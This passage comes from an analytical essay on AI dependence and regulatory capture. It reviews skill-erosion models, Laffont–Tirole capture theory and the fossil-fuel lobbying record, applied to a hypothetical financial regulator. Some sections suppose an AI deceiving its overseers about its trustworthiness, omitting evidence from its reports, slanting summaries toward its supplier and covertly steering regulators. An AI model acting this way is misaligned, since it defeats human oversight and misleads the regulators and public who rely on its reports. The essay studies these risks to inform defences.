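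Rubber-stamping also makes sense only while the agent's proposals are harmless on average. Aghion and Tirole note that if some proposals would hurt the principal, she could refuse to approve any proposal until the agent showed that it wouldn't hurt her. This works when she can verify what the agent shows her, but much less well when she has to take its word.

### How skill and delegation affect each other

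Aghion and Tirole's principal can start checking again at any time, unlike a person who has forgotten how to check. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, separates these two problems because they need different remedies. People who check less because checking benefits them less may respond to better incentives, while people who have lost the skill may need practice or retraining.

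Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model the loss of skill. A person faces a stream of similar tasks, does some alone and gives the rest to an AI. The person's skill is θ, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance. The share of tasks that goes to the AI is p, and the AI's own skill is a, on the same scale as θ. Two equations describe how skill and delegation change over time:

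dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, the learning term (1 − p)(1 − θ) multiplies the share of work the person still does by their room for improvement. The forgetting term Δpθ multiplies the share handed over by the person's skill and a decay parameter Δ. In the second equation, (1 − θ)² is the person's average error when working alone and (1 − a)² is the AI's. Delegation grows when the AI's error is smaller and shrinks when the person's is smaller, at a speed set by κ. The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) keep θ and p between 0 and 1. Huang and Vishnoi chose these factors for mathematical convenience and don't claim that human learning has exactly this form.

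If a person always delegates a fixed share p of the work, their skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), whatever its starting level. With Δ equal to 2, a person who delegates a fifth of the work ends up with a skill of 0.67, and one who delegates half ends up with 0.33.

Letting delegation respond to performance changes the picture. There are now two stable outcomes. In one the person has full skill and delegates nothing, and in the other the person has no skill and delegates everything. Between them lies a saddle point, a balance that almost any nudge destroys, like a ball resting at the top of a pass between two valleys. It sits where the person is exactly as skilled as the AI and

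p = (1 − a)/(1 − a + Δa)

A boundary through the saddle point marks a threshold of delegation for each level of skill. People who start above the threshold gradually become dependent, and people who start below it recover their independence.

For someone exactly as skilled as the AI, the tipping point is the value of p in that formula. With Δ equal to 2, it is 33 per cent when the AI's skill is 0.5, about 18 per cent when it is 0.7, and about 5 per cent when it is 0.9. The tipping point falls as skill rises because an expert has little left to learn from another day's practice and a lot to forget.

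A small AI lead causes dependence more easily when the person and the AI are both highly skilled. With κ = 3, a person with a skill of 0.4 who delegates a tenth of the work to an AI with a skill of 0.5 initially gains about 0.11 in skill per unit of time, while delegation rises by only 0.03. The person soon overtakes the AI and stops using it. If the person's skill is 0.8 and the AI's is 0.9, with the same share of work delegated, skill initially rises by only 0.003 per unit of time, while delegation rises by 0.008. Forgetting soon outpaces learning, and the person gradually becomes dependent. The tipping point is about 24 per cent delegation for the first person and under 4 per cent for the second.

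This is less reassuring for the scenario because the first person avoids dependence by becoming more skilled than the AI. In the model, that is always possible if the AI is imperfect, but practice may never close the gap with an AI somewhat smarter than humans. The closest case in the model is a perfect AI, with a skill of 1, where any amount of delegation ends in dependence.

Dependence also does little visible harm in the model while the AI keeps working. A fully dependent person makes the same errors as the AI, and with an AI skill of 0.9 the average error is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a person who starts out less skilled than the AI and uses it will eventually perform worse than they would have without it. But this is partly because anyone in their model who keeps practising approaches perfection. The more serious loss is that nobody can take over when the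 AI fails, or tell that it has failed.

Huang and Vishnoi say that the model describes patterns and isn't calibrated to human behaviour, and they demonstrate their method for estimating its parameters on invented data. They did find the same two outcomes after making several changes, such as giving the person two skills or adding noise to the delegation decision. Letting people learn from the AI's answers raises the lowest skill level. If that learning is as strong as forgetting, a fully dependent person keeps half as much skill as the AI has. But other reasonable models don't produce two outcomes. In one version of the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), people choose how much effort to make and are all equally good at checking the AI's output, and their skills cluster around a single level.

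### A threshold near 0.85

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a similar model with two additions, social pressure and a small ability to relearn from nothing. H is human capability, D the share of tasks delegated and K the AI's capability. The equations are

dH/dt = r(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)M

Here r is the learning rate, which Park and colleagues write as α, and β is the forgetting rate. The small number ε, which they set at 0.01, represents schools, manuals and anything else that lets people start again from zero. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ is how sensitive they are to this. They also delegate more when others around them do, where M is the average level of delegation and δ is the strength of the pressure to conform. For any K below 1, the model has the same two stable outcomes as Huang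 and Vishnoi's, with a saddle point between them.

Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with the AI failing at random in 5 per cent of steps, and ran the simulation 50 times for each value of K. Average human capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at a K of 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90 and to 0.05 at 0.95. It dropped most steeply near a K of 0.85, and this point moved between about 0.82 and 0.92 as they varied the other parameters. They call this an enrichment paradox, after a result in ecology in which a richer food supply destabilises a population of predators and prey.

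The threshold of 0.85 depends heavily on how skilled people are, and how much they already delegate, when the AI arrives. The simulated people all started with a capability of about 0.8 and delegated about a tenth of their work. When Park and colleagues started the equations from a capability of 0.95 and 2 per cent delegation, people kept nearly all their skill for every K below 1. Park and colleagues attribute the threshold to random fluctuations that push people across the boundary, and they describe it as a hypothesis derived from the model.

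Park and colleagues also estimated where real systems fall on the scale by dividing AI scores on four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law by the scores of human experts. This gave 0.86 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in 2025. They recognise that exam results are a rough guide to how well a system does a job. The method also caps each ratio at 1, so it can't represent an AI that is better than the experts, like the one in this scenario. In the equations, the independent outcome disappears when K is above 1. This agrees with Huang and Vishnoi's result that, with a perfect AI, everyone eventually becomes dependent if people delegate whenever the machine does better and no human can match it.

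There is little evidence for the model. Park and colleagues chose a separate forgetting rate to match each of four findings of lost skill, including one from a study of AI-assisted colonoscopy and one from a study of AI tutoring. One adjustable number can always match one observation, so these matches don't test the model.

They also fitted it to mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, using 102 results from 15 countries. The model accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation with three parameters. Two simpler statistical models accounted for more, 96.1 and 98.1 per cent, but needed 16 and 30 parameters, so Park and colleagues' model scored better on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters.

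But this fit used only the first equation, so it did not test the threshold or the two outcomes, which come from the second. Park and colleagues measured delegation by the share of each country's population that used the internet, which is a poor guide to how much mathematics pupils hand to a machine. A country's scores may also fall because of curriculum changes, demographic shifts or the pandemic. The fit shows only that falling scores are compatible with a model of forgetting.

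### Mandatory practice

The obvious remedy is to make people do some of the work themselves. Park and colleagues simulated this with an AI capability of 0.9:

| Share of work done without AI | Human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
| 10 per cent | 0.218 |
| 20 per cent | 0.305 |
| 30 per cent | 0.418 |
| 40 per cent | 0.528 |

Park and colleagues emphasise that one AI-free day a week preserves 92 per cent more capability than no requirement, but the baseline is so low that people still end up with less than a third of full competence. Only the 40 per cent rule leaves capability above 0.5, which Park and colleagues treat as the level needed for resilience. This model suggests that if the Retail Finance Office required its supervisors to work a tenth of all cases without help, they would lose nearly as much skill as they would with no requirement.

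The same simulations suggest that unreliable AI preserves skill. With a K of 0.9, average capability was 0.127 when the AI never failed and 0.346 when it failed in a quarter of time steps, because each failure forced people to practise. Few organisations would buy a system that failed that often, but they could schedule periods when people work without it. The US aviation regulator already recommends that airline pilots do more manual flying when their workload is low.

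Huang and Vishnoi's model suggests a different remedy, which is to make delegation less attractive. They add a penalty to each delegated task, which could be a real cost or deliberate friction, and show that people then delegate as if the AI were less skilled. To make people treat an AI with a skill of 0.9 as though its skill were 0.5, the penalty would have to be 0.24, which is large on a scale where the worst possible error counts as 1. It would work by making people turn down help that was better than their own work, and an organisation with competitors might not keep it up.

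These remedies are probably most useful early on. In both 2026 models, a modest amount of practice can keep a skilled person who delegates little from crossing the boundary, but someone already far past it needs much more. None of the figures is precise enough to base a rule on.

### Whether lost skill comes back

Park and colleagues make the stronger claim that the loss is practically irreversible. They write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. They reason that people with no skill relearn at a rate of only rε, so recovery should take on the order of 1/(rε) time units. With r = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, they give about 2,000 time units for recovery from zero to half of full capability.

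Their own equation gives a much shorter time. If people stop delegating, D is zero and the first equation becomes

dH/dt = r(H + ε)(1 − H)

Solving it, the time needed to climb from zero to a capability of H is

ln[(H + ε)/(ε(1 − H))] / [r(1 + ε)]

For H = 0.5, this is about 4.6/r, or 92 time units. The rate rε applies only at the very start, and recovery then speeds up because each bit of recovered skill makes the next easier to learn. Even at a constant rate of rε, reaching one half would take 1,000 units, not 2,000. Elsewhere in the same paper, Park and colleagues report a recovery time of 77.8 units, which is close to the correct answer.

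Recovery, at 92 time units, is not slow compared with the loss. At Park and colleagues' forgetting rate of 0.03, a person who delegates everything takes about 150 units to lose 99 per cent of a skill. Park and colleagues never fix the length of a unit for a whole society. If a unit is a week, recovery takes less than two years, and if it is a month, a little under eight. The three years that the head of the Office quoted to the minister would fall within that range. Partial withdrawal also helps. Holding delegation at half of all tasks would bring skill back up to about 0.4.

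So lasting dependence requires that delegation stay high, and the second equation shows why it might. Suppose people have lost the skill entirely, the AI's capability is 0.9, and an order to stop using it leaves 1 per cent of tasks delegated. If people are then free to choose, delegation grows back to half of all tasks within about ten time units, when their skill is still below 0.01. The AI is still far better than they are, so each of them has good reason to return to it. In the model, this temptation keeps people dependent, and anyone who resists it for long enough can relearn the skill.

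This is the lock-in described in the scenario's fourth claim. A government that cared enough could wait the years that relearning takes, at least for air traffic controllers or bank supervisors, but a single firm with competitors probably couldn't.

### What the equations leave out

None of the three models contains an AI that plots. Huang and Vishnoi's model and Park and colleagues' model describe unplanned drift, and they represent the AI only as a level of performance, with no aims. Aghion and Tirole's agent is closer to a schemer, since he has his own preferences and may withhold information that would make checking easier. He does so when he is well informed and would get little of what he wants if the principal got what she wanted. A very capable system with its own aims would be in that position.

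But the principal in their model knows α, the chance that the agent's interests match hers. A deceptive system would try to make her overestimate it. Suppose she believes α is 0.9 when it is really 0.5, and the system knows the answer 95 per cent of the time. With the same cost of checking as before, she still informs herself in only 14.5 per cent of cases. The system now gets something she wouldn't have chosen in 41 per cent of decisions, while she expects this to happen in 8 per cent. Experiments are needed to show whether real systems can mislead their overseers this badly.

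The models also mostly leave out how institutions hire and train people. Park and colleagues' simulation replaces 2 per cent of people at each step, but the newcomers have the average skill of those already there. A real regulator can recruit people who trained elsewhere, or keep a small team that works without AI. Average skill may matter less to a regulator than whether anyone can still do the job. Park and colleagues found that average skill fell less in the simulation than in the equations, because some people who delegated little stayed highly skilled.

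Organisations can also act to preserve skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models a firm that gives up some current output to keep its workers engaged, because they will need the skill when the AI fails. It also notes that European Union law requires those who deploy certain AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which helps only if such people still exist. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people learn to check AI by doing routine work, so automating that work removes the training for future checkers. If that is right, recovery could take longer than 4.6/r, because the people who could teach the skill would have retired too. This delay would be an institutional effect that does not follow from the equations.

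These models also leave out politics. They treat the learning rate, the pressure to conform and the cost of checking as fixed numbers, but companies lobby over such things, for instance over how much a regulator can spend on staff or how much they must disclose. Aghion and Tirole's model has a boss and a subordinate but no public whose interests the boss is supposed to serve. (Tirole examined that arrangement separately, in work on regulatory capture with the economist Jean-Jacques Laffont.) Cultural capture of the Office's supervisors would appear in the model only as a rise in α. The supervisors would check less and feel better served, which would look the same in the equations as if the AI had become more trustworthy.

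## How regulators are captured: theory and the fossil-fuel record

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss checks her subordinate for her own benefit. A regulator checks firms on behalf of the public, most of whom never look at the results, while the firms employ people to watch the regulator. Economists have studied this imbalance since 1971, when George Stigler published *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. Stigler and Claire Friedland had earlier looked for evidence that regulating electricity companies lowered prices for consumers and found none. Stigler then asked why such regulation existed at all.

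### Concentrated gains and scattered losses

George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and run it mainly for their own benefit. The economist Sam Peltzman explains the reasoning in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection published by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues. Suppose a rule lets five insurers overcharge ten million customers by £5 a year each. Each insurer gains £10 million a year, enough to pay for many lawyers and lobbyists. Each customer loses £5, too little to justify spending an afternoon finding out about the rule. Economists call such a customer rationally ignorant. Customers who did find out would still have to organise, and each would prefer somebody else to do the work.

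The theory explains how existing agencies behave better than it explains why regulation begins or ends. Peltzman accepts that industries often fight new rules and mostly influence what happens afterwards. He also saw a powerful lobby lose once other people stopped tolerating the arrangement it protected. In 1970 and 1971 he sat on a White House committee that wanted more competition in road and rail freight. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, told the committee to drop the plan, because most of the 435 representatives had truckers and a branch of the truckers' union in their districts. A few years later, as president, Ford made the same reform a priority, and within five years Congress had enacted everything on the committee's list. By then inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, and the bankrupt railways were costing taxpayers billions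 of dollars.

### How an agency comes to hide what it knows

Stigler treated the regulator almost as a prize that the industry wins. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole examined how the regulator works, using a three-party chain of legislature, agency and firm. Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) organises much of the later research around a similar chain.

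In a simplified version, the firm's costs may be high or low, and at first only the firm knows which. The agency sometimes finds proof that they are low. It can report the proof or keep quiet, but it can't forge it. If it keeps quiet, the legislature pays the firm as though its costs were high, and a low-cost firm pockets the difference, R. The firm would gladly share R with the agency's officials. It can't pay them openly, though, so it has to use favours or the promise of a job, and some of the value disappears on the way. If each £1 of benefit to the officials costs the firm £(1 + λ), silence can be worth at most R/(1 + λ) to them. They hide what they know when

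s < R/(1 + λ)

where s is what they gain by reporting it.

Suppose a single insurer covers every flood-prone home in the country, and the legislature lets it charge enough to cover its costs. The insurer reports costs of £100 million a year, but the Retail Finance Office finds that they are really £80 million, so R is £20 million. If favours cost the insurer twice what they are worth to the officials, λ is 1, and the officials can gain £10 million by staying silent. A promotion worth £1 million won't persuade them to report the true costs.

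The legislature could respond in three ways. It could raise the reward for reporting to £10 million and still save the public £10 million. It could ban gifts and later employment, which would make favours more expensive for the insurer to deliver. If each £1 of favours cost the insurer £20, silence would be worth only £1 million to the regulator. Or it could refuse to pay more than £90 million whatever the insurer says. That would halve R, but an insurer whose costs really were £100 million would stop covering the homes. Laffont and Tirole conclude that a legislature worried about capture should reduce what the firm has at stake, even if some efficiency is lost.

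All these remedies work on an official who has the proof and is tempted to hide it. Suppose that an AI system reads the insurer's books for the Office and leaves the £20 million out of its report. The officials would have no proof to hide, so rewarding honesty and banning gifts would be useless. Laffont and Tirole assume that the agency finds its own evidence, and the AI would make that assumption false without bribing anyone.

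### Jobs, expertise and shared assumptions

The revolving door, through which staff move between a regulator and the industry it regulates, is the obvious legal way to deliver a favour, but its effect on enforcement is less obvious. An official who wants a job with a bank may go easy on banks, or may pursue them aggressively to demonstrate skill as a lawyer. DeHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found evidence that better fitted the second explanation. Contacts are still worth money, however. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost about 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office.

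Firms can also get the rules they want because they know more than their regulators. The political scientist Nolan McCarty models a field so complicated that the agency must learn about it from the firms. According to Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, the firms in this model profit from their expertise, and a legislature may even end up preferring an agency that sympathises with them. The resulting rules favour industry even though the regulators are honest. They may still be the best rules available if the alternatives are a ban or no regulation.

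Wallach doubts McCarty's assumptions that enough spending can always buy accurate knowledge and that firms fully understand the harm they do. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes Alan Turing's remark that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it. A regulator of AI may therefore depend on firms for knowledge that the firms don't have.

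In cultural capture, according to the legal scholar James Kwak, regulators come to identify with the people they regulate, defer to those of high status, and avoid quarrels with those they meet face to face. This can happen without job offers or secrecy. Businesses can also influence regulators through the professions that advise them. The economist Luigi Zingales argues that academic economists, whom agencies rely on for neutral advice, tend to favour business because they want its data and board seats.

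*Cultural capture among regulators* (Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) reviews 39 studies and finds seven different descriptions of cultural capture and ten proposed mechanisms, which it groups under five headings (closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks). It defines cultural capture as social and psychological processes that bias regulators' beliefs and behaviour toward those of the regulated party and push other viewpoints aside. It also offers 33 behavioural signs that researchers could look for. These signs are new, so the review does not show how common cultural capture is.

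Most of these mechanisms depend on people whose status regulators defer to or whom they meet socially, and an AI system has neither status nor a social life. It could still make regulators think more alike, because every supervisor at the Office reads summaries from the same system. If the summaries reflect the supplier's idea of a good test, supervisors could absorb that idea without ever meeting anyone from the supplier.

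### What counts as proof

Almost any rule favours somebody, so it is easy to see capture everywhere. In the introduction to their book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a strict test. Anyone alleging capture has to say what the public interest required, show that regulation repeatedly moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended and caused this shift. Wallach notes that the editors themselves admit that probably no case meets this standard without controversy.

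Some famous cases of alleged capture hold up poorly against this standard. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later writers blamed established broadcasters who wanted to keep competitors out. Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record and found that engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and some of the strongest support for expansion came from broadcasters. Mine safety is another example. Mine regulators are tougher after publicised disasters and more lenient under some governments than others, and Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer attribute this partly to elections.

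The book's closing chapter, by Moss and Carpenter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, treats capture as a matter of degree. Suppose a regulation brings benefits B at a cost K, capture destroys C of the value, and the rule is worth having if what remains is at least η. Capture is weak as long as

B − K − C ≥ η

and strong once the inequality fails. Take a safety rule with benefits of £100 million and costs of £60 million, and set η at zero. If lobbying weakens the rule by £25 million, the public still gains £15 million and should keep it. If the damage is £50 million, the public would be better off without the rule. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is quite rare, and they think many agencies have built up good defences almost without anyone noticing.

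Defences against capture include public consultation, courts that can strike down a badly reasoned decision, independent scientific staff, consumer representatives, official devil's advocates and a press that reports scandals. In 1980, Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste despite fierce objections from the chemical industry, after the chemicals buried at Love Canal filled the news. Splitting oversight among several regulators can also help, because a firm then has more people to win over. But if the underlying problem is a shortage of expertise, McCarty's analysis suggests that splitting a small staff would make each part more dependent on the industry.

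Wallach thinks some contributors to the book find capture wherever they dislike the policy, and that people can use the word to accuse opponents of bad faith without showing what is wrong with a decision. His warning is fair for the AI debate too, where people could apply the label both to a lenient rule that helps developers and to a strict one that keeps out their smaller rivals.

### What Exxon knew

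Fossil fuels provide a long-running test of whether an industry can hold off regulation that threatens it. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares the available forecasts that ExxonMobil's scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method, 63 to 83 per cent of the forecasts proved accurate. On average the scientists expected about 0.2°C of warming per decade, and their forecasts were at least as accurate as those of academic and government modellers of the time. They also rejected the idea of a coming ice age and correctly predicted roughly when human-caused warming would become detectable.

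ExxonMobil's leaders publicly stressed uncertainty and disparaged the climate models. The company denies that it misled people, but its public statements are hard to reconcile with the forecasts.

This is good evidence of what the company knew and said, but it is incomplete evidence of capture because it doesn't trace how those statements affected any regulator's decision. It also fits poorly with theories that centre on the firm's private information, since governments had equally good forecasts from their own scientists. Exxon's advantage, if it had one, was in making well-established findings look unsettled, which takes money and a public platform more than superior intelligence.

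### The price of one lost bill

In 2009 the US House of Representatives passed the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits, but it failed in the Senate. According to the University of Chicago's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against the bill. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) tried to work out what the lobbying achieved.

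Meng and Rode first had to identify which firms stood to gain or lose. At the time, people could bet on whether the United States would adopt such a scheme, and the betting price gave a running estimate of the bill's chances. emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* describes how Meng and Rode compared this price with share prices. They classed a firm as an expected winner if its shares rose when the bill's chances improved, and as an expected loser if its shares fell. They matched each firm's stake with its lobbying records and used a game-theoretic model to estimate what would have happened without lobbying.

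EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* reports that the bill would have had a 55 per cent chance of passing without the lobbying, against 42 per cent with it. That 13-point reduction cost society an expected $60 billion in climate damage that the bill would have prevented, which implies that the whole bill was worth about $460 billion. The expected winners spent more than the expected losers, but the losers' spending was more effective, which suggests that blocking a law is easier than passing one. Meng and Rode propose giving free permits to carefully chosen firms so that they have less reason to fight the bill.

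The 55 per cent depends on the model, because nobody observed the world without lobbying. Even if the figure is right, it suggests the industry was less than all-powerful, since the bill would have had a 45 per cent chance of failing anyway. If reformers had five independent attempts at these odds, lobbying would raise the chance that all five failed from about 2 per cent to about 7 per cent. In practice, they don't get independent attempts. After Waxman–Markey, Congress didn't pass a major climate law until 2022, so a modest push at the right moment gave opponents more than a decade of delay.

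### A scandalous agency

The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling for the US Department of the Interior, looks at first like a clear case of regulatory capture. Investigators documented bribery, lavish gifts and improper relationships between its staff and oil companies. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and caused an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

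The political scientist Christopher Carrigan accepts the misconduct but disputes the conclusion. Voters and elected politicians wanted more domestic oil, and they had given the agency potentially incompatible aims. When it hurried to open 5.8 million acres of the Gulf to drilling, it was doing what they had asked. On Carrigan's account, honest officials might have made many of the same decisions. The industry could still share the blame, since oil companies may have helped to create the demand for drilling. After the spill, the Department of the Interior abolished the agency and set up new ones, the kind of fresh start Moss and Carpenter recommend when capture is severe.

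### A repeal that went further than industry asked

The most recent episode concerns the endangerment finding, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally concluded in 2009 that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The finding obliged the agency to regulate vehicle emissions and supported its rules for other sources. Courts rejected challenges to it in 2012 and 2023, according to Mondaq's *The Future of Climate Change Regulation and Litigation*.

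On 12 February 2026 the EPA rescinded the finding, along with all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. On 17 September it also repealed most of its 2024 carbon limits for power plants, according to Johansson (2026) in *GHG Standards Repeal*. Health groups, environmental groups and about half the states have sued over the rescission. On 5 October the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it while the case continues, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. The litigation was still pending on 19 November, Jones (2026) reports in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*, so the rescission is in force and no court has yet decided whether it is lawful.

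The fossil-fuel industry did not ask for all of the EPA's rescission of the 2009 endangerment finding, though it looks like the industry's greatest victory. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the main US oil lobby, had fought the vehicle standards in court and supported their repeal. But its president said the group would not support repealing the finding for power plants and factories, according to Reuters' *US oil lobby group backs repeal of key climate rule for vehicles* (2026). The lobbying tracker InfluenceMap records that the National Association of Manufacturers asked the EPA to leave the finding in place. *The legal reasoning behind the endangerment rescission* (Jenks and Dewey, 2026) calls the action "largely unwanted by industry". One reason is that federal regulation gives companies some protection against lawsuits and a different set of rules in each state.

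By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the oil lobby's intent and action are clear for vehicles but largely missing for the wider repeal, which an elected president wanted. Decades of industry-funded doubt may have shaped the president's party until it went further than its funders. That would be consistent with either cultural capture of the whole party or sincere conviction, and nobody has found a good way to distinguish the two.

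The defences partly worked. The EPA's original proposal relied on a report by five scientists whom the Department of Energy had chosen for their critical views. A federal court held that the department had broken the law requiring advisory committees to be open and balanced, according to Harvard's environmental law programme, EELP. The final rule dropped the scientific argument and relied on a narrow reading of the EPA's legal powers. If the Supreme Court accepts that reading, no later administration could use the same part of the law to limit greenhouse gases from vehicles, whatever the evidence or the voters' wishes, unless Congress changed the law.

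### Carbon lock-in and where the industry lost

Gregory Unruh's *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000) explains why fossil fuels would be hard to give up even without lobbyists. Technologies and institutions develop together. Petrol cars brought filling stations, mechanics, suburbs, engineering courses, and government departments that build roads. Each made buying a petrol car more sensible, and each came with people whose livelihood depended on it. An electric car had to compete with the whole arrangement. Nobody needed to plan this, so carbon lock-in is relevant to unplanned drift as well as to capture.

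Lock-in slowed change but did not stop it. Britain passed its Climate Change Act in 2008 with hardly any opposition in Parliament, and closed its last coal power station in 2024. In the United States, coal's share of electricity fell from about half in 2005 to about 15 per cent in 2024, although coal companies had loyal allies in Congress throughout. Congress also passed the 2022 climate law despite the lobbying, partly because the law offered subsidies where Waxman–Markey had set limits. It cut back many of those subsidies in 2025.

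These defeats are smaller than they look. Cheap natural gas, another fossil fuel, caused much of American coal's decline, and worldwide coal use reached a record in 2024. The same thing could happen with AI, because the cheapest replacement for an AI system that a regulator is unhappy with will be another AI system. Switching would weaken the first supplier's hold on the regulator, but it wouldn't return any decisions to people.

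### Russell's comparison

Stuart Russell compares the fossil-fuel industry to AI in a Financial Times interview reprinted in the NZ Herald. Society set up the industry with the fixed objective of maximising profit, he says, and the industry has won. It consists of people but functions as a machine, and he calls it "a sort of a superintelligent entity" that has outwitted the rest of the human race. He claims that an organisation pursuing the wrong goal can defeat a society of people who are just as clever as its staff.

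The fixed objective is the most convincing part of the comparison, at least for a single company. The industry as a whole is less unified. Firms lobbied on both sides of Waxman–Markey, trade groups disagreed about the endangerment finding, and gas producers took coal's customers. It is unclear whether many copies of one AI system would cooperate more reliably than rival companies do. They might share an aim, but their different owners would give them conflicting instructions.

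The fossil-fuel industry gained time, though it would be too strong to say it has won, given the laws that passed and the power stations that closed. The delay benefited the industry because emissions accumulate while politicians argue. Delay would help AI in a different way, because with each year that the Retail Finance Office relies on its system, more of the supervisors who could work without it retire.

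"Outwitted" is the weakest part of the comparison. The company's scientists forecast about as well as other scientists did, and the firms that wanted the Waxman–Markey bill outspent the firms that defeated it. The opponents had the easier task, since the political system makes it easier to block a bill than to pass one. This supports the scenario in one respect, because it shows that influence doesn't require great intelligence. But it also means that more intelligence may not help much, and that an AI would need some of the other things that companies have.

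| Resource | Fossil-fuel companies | An AI system with its own aims |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Their own profits | Lacks it, but could steer what its owner or user spends |
| Legal standing | They can sue, appeal and join cases | Lacks it, and would need a company to act for it |
| Employees and local voters | Workers in many constituencies | Lacks them, but could borrow users who depend on it |
| Contacts and jobs to offer | Former officials on the payroll | Lacks them, though its developer may have them |
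| Specialist knowledge | Their own books, sites and products | Has it, and may also see the regulator's files |
| A place in the regulator's daily work | Usually outside, sending in submissions | Has it wherever the regulator uses the system |

An AI system's lack of legal standing matters a good deal, because it can't go to court in its own name. The oil lobby challenged the vehicle standards in court, and in 2026 it applied to join the endangerment case on the EPA's side. The AI's position could change. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of company through which AI agents could own assets. It considers the objection that this would give resources to a system that was only pretending to behave well, and replies that such a system would seek resources anyway, and that authorities can monitor and confiscate the assets they can see. This seems right about money in a registered account,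 but less convincing about political influence, which a court can't confiscate once the AI has spent the money.

It is harder to judge whether an AI system could win the support of voters. The truckers' lobby was strong because representatives knew that truckers would vote against them. An AI system has no district of its own, but its users might play that role. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports Russell's observation that AI can already speak directly to billions of people. But speaking to people does not make their livelihoods depend on the system, and that kind of dependence is what made truckers and coal miners so persuasive. Companies that have built their business around a system may be better allies than its individual users, because they would lose money if a regulator restricted it.

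An AI is also weaker than an industry in one way that the table leaves out. An oil company can lobby openly for a softer rule without being dismantled, but an AI caught steering its overseers would probably be retrained or removed, so it would have to work in secret. However, it would have no disaffected employees to leak evidence of what it was doing.

The fossil-fuel record is therefore much better evidence for capture by companies than for capture by AI. A company that sells AI to a regulator has everything in the middle column, and its product gives it the last two entries in the right-hand one. It can sue, hire former officials and fund campaigns, while its system sorts the evidence the regulator relies on. Russell's recent warnings are also about companies. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 he accused governments of letting private firms "play Russian roulette with every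 human being on earth".

The oil industry offers less guidance on a place inside the regulator than on any other resource. Exxon never wrote the EPA's summary of the climate evidence, and government scientists had their own forecasts, so anyone could eventually compare the company's claims with the truth. At the Retail Finance Office, the supplier's system summarises the consultation responses, inspects the firms and drafts the rule. If it slightly favoured its supplier in all three tasks, people could check its work against outside evidence only if someone had kept an independent record.

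The usual defences would then depend on who still had independent information. Public consultation helps little if one system reads all the replies. Two regulators are no safer than one if they buy the same model. *Superintelligence and Law* discusses using some AI agents to check whether others obey the law, but warns that a very capable agent could avoid open violations while committing hidden ones. Courts remain outside this process, and judges are harder to capture than officials, but a court can act only after somebody brings a case. The insurers' shared model overcharged older homeowners for a year before anyone knew there was a case to bring.

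## Experiments on people who rely on AI advice

Most defences against a slanted AI adviser depend on somebody noticing that its advice is wrong. At the Retail Finance Office, that person would be a supervisor with sixty prepared actions to approve each morning. Researchers have run many experiments on people in roughly this position, but few of the participants were public officials, and most of the sessions were short.

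### Accepting wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. Few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong so often, so the experiment is better evidence of how much trust in AI advice can reduce skilled people's accuracy than of how often it does.

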